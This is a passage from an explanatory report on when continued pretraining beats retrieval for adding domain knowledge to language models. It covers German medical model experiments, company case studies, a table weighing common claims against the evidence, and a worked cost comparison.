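The medical model's 6.8-point advantage was statistically significant, but neither effect of retrieval was. Exam questions often describe a patient and ask for the next step, which depends more on reasoning than on recalling facts. Buskila also suggests that a model this small may struggle to use three extra passages, and that the explanations may have been a poor source. A better index could change the result. The study also doesn't separate the effect of continued pretraining from that of the rest of MedGemma's medical training.

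Retrieval can also fall short on a company's own software. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes C3 AI, a business software company whose programming system doesn't appear in public data. General models with retrieval alone passed only 11% of the company's internal coding test. Adding agents and tools raised that to about 60%, but each response took around two minutes. C3 AI then trained its own model. The figures come from the company, which has an interest in promoting that model.

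### Using both

Combining continued pretraining with retrieval has had mixed results. When Ovadia and colleagues tested models on academic subjects, those with continued pretraining and retrieval beat the original models with retrieval in only 8 of 30 comparisons and tied in 5. The continued pretraining was light and may have damaged the models' ability to read the retrieved passages.

Training on better text seems to combine more successfully with retrieval. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a thesis that includes the EntiGraph experiments, reports that retrieval and training on rewritten text complemented each other.

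A trained model still benefits from searching the text it trained on. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, then let them search either that text or unfamiliar text from the same source. In models with at least 728 million parameters, searching the training text gave 72 to 92% of the gain from searching unfamiliar text, measured by the probability of the right answer. An organisation that trains a model on its documents therefore has good reason to keep its search system.

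On multiple-choice tests, retrieval improved accuracy more in the larger and longer-trained models, which fits Buskila's suggestion that small models use extra passages poorly. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) found that searching the pretraining text saved more compute in science and mathematics than in the humanities or social sciences.

Continued pretraining can also improve search. Users often describe a problem in different words from the documents, so some systems have a model rewrite each question before searching. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) continued pretraining that model on the domain's documents. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 42.8% to 48.9% with continued pretraining alone, to 52.6% with training on examples of good rewrites alone, and to 62.2% with both. On two other sets, continued pretraining alone added only 1.3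 points. The method suits this use because the model has to learn the field's vocabulary, but the facts still come from the documents.

### A small medical model against a larger general one

An organisation can also use a larger general model. German hospitals often can't, because data protection rules push them towards models small enough to run on their own computers. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier German medical experiments, asked in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* how much of the gap between small and large models continued pretraining can close.

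To build a corpus, the researchers had a large model label about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not, trained a small classifier on those labels, and used it to sort the rest of a collection of 428 million pages. This left 7.3 million pages, or about 10 billion tokens. The researchers continued pretraining three instruction-tuned models on this text for two passes, then merged each with its original version. The table shows average accuracy on four German medical tests.

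| Model | Original | After training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Training closed about half of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the general 24-billion-parameter model. The smaller model nearly caught up in anatomy (65.2 against 66.7) but stayed far behind on medical exam questions (54.2 against 68.8). When GPT-4.1-mini compared the two models' answers to open questions, the smaller model won 31% of the comparisons, up from 9% before training.

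Medical content accounts for only part of the gain. Qwen2.5 reached 62.9 when the same training and merging process used randomly chosen German web pages instead, so more than half of its 6.2-point improvement came from more German text of any kind. Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the exact split is uncertain.

The side effects varied by model. The merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before, while Qwen2.5 did not have this problem. The 24-billion-parameter model improved on the medical tests, but its score on German school mathematics problems fell from 65.0 to 56.9, and the judge preferred the original model's answers.

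The tests were machine-translated, which adds some noise. The study also included no retrieval and no general model above 24 billion parameters. It shows that training improves a small model that has no documents to search, but not that training is better than giving the same model a searchable medical reference work.

### How quickly newer general models catch up

A newer general model can outperform an older specialised one. In the German study, switching from Mistral 7B to the newer Qwen2.5 7B raised the average score by 9.3 points without any continued pretraining, which was more than continued pretraining added to either model. The specialised Mistral model scored 56.5, still below the ordinary Qwen model's 59.1.

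BioMistral, built in 2024 by continuing the pretraining of a Mistral model on biomedical papers, scored 48.2 on the German tests even after merging. Within a year, the ordinary Qwen2.5 scored almost 11 points higher. The comparison puts BioMistral at a disadvantage because its corpus was mostly English.

Training the newer model again restores the advantage, as it did when Qwen rose to 65.3, but the developer has to keep doing it. Lorica reports that C3 AI has repeated its process over five generations of open models. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) argues that any method that stores knowledge in parameters has to add it again to each new model, so the original documents have to remain the authoritative record. The developer can reuse the prepared corpus and the tests, which makes later runs easier than the first.

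### What each approach is good for

People who build these systems often recommend one approach or the other for reasons that nobody has tested directly. The first four claims in this table favour retrieval, and the other four favour training.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Retrieval is more accurate on exact facts | Tested several times. Training has come level only on short passages with thousands of rewrites. |
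| Retrieval copes better with changing facts | Partly tested. It did better on recent news, but the comparisons above didn't replace an old fact with a new one. |
| Retrieval lets users check the source | True of the design, but these studies didn't measure how often the source supports the answer. |
| Retrieval can respect access rights | Untested here. A search can skip documents that a user may not open, while a trained model's parameters are the same for everyone. |
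| Training teaches a field's vocabulary | Tested. Loss on domain text falls, and search queries improve. |
| Training improves background judgement | Partly tested. Scores on medical exams rose, but those exams mix recall with reasoning. |
| Training gives faster answers | Tested for reading time. Rakotonirina and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B needs 0.4 to 0.8 seconds to read 120,000 tokens of documents, which a trained model can skip. |
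| Training helps with questions that no search can anticipate | Barely tested. The EntiGraph model could answer an open question without being pointed to an article, but models do badly at chaining newly learned facts. |

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default for companies whose models must answer questions about private documents, but notes that if the search finds the wrong passage, the model will quote it.

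### A cost example

Training costs money once, while retrieval adds document tokens to every question. If both gave equally good answers, training would pay for itself after

number of questions = cost of training ÷ (added tokens per question × price per token)

The German team's Qwen2.5 run used 64 GPUs for 64 hours, or 4,096 GPU-hours. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, a search adds 3,000 tokens to each question, and the model reads a million tokens for $0.10, the run costs about $8,200 and saves $0.0003 per question. It would pay for itself after about 27 million questions, which would take almost four years at a company whose 1,000 employees each ask 20 questions a day. If each question needed an 11,000-token document, like the patient records in the Amazon tests, it would take about a year. Caching the model's processing of frequently retrieved documents would make retrieval cheaper and lengthen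 the payback time.

If the company replaces its model every year, it has to recover the cost of the training run within that year, which takes about 75,000 questions a day at 3,000 tokens each.

A small collection needs much less computation. Rewriting a million tokens of manuals into 350 million, at an assumed $1 per million, would cost $350. Training once on the rewritten text, at the German run's speed, would take about 65 GPU-hours and cost $130. The $480 total would pay for itself after 1.6 million questions, or 80 days of questions at the same company.

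Staff usually cost far more than either run. Lorica reports that the final training run for Thomson, Thomson Reuters' model, cost less than $450,000 in compute, while the company's chief technology officer put the whole two-year effort at about $40 million. Thomson Reuters also trained the model to use the company's own search tools, not to avoid searching. The model accounts for 5 to 10% of the computing used to run models in the company's legal assistant, mainly for analysing large sets of documents.

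Differences in answer quality change the calculation most. In the Amazon tests with one document at a time, LoRA scored about nine points lower than putting the document in the prompt. Training would save three cents per hundred questions. If the lower score meant nine more wrong answers per hundred, each extra mistake would have to cost the company less than a third of a cent for training to be worthwhile.
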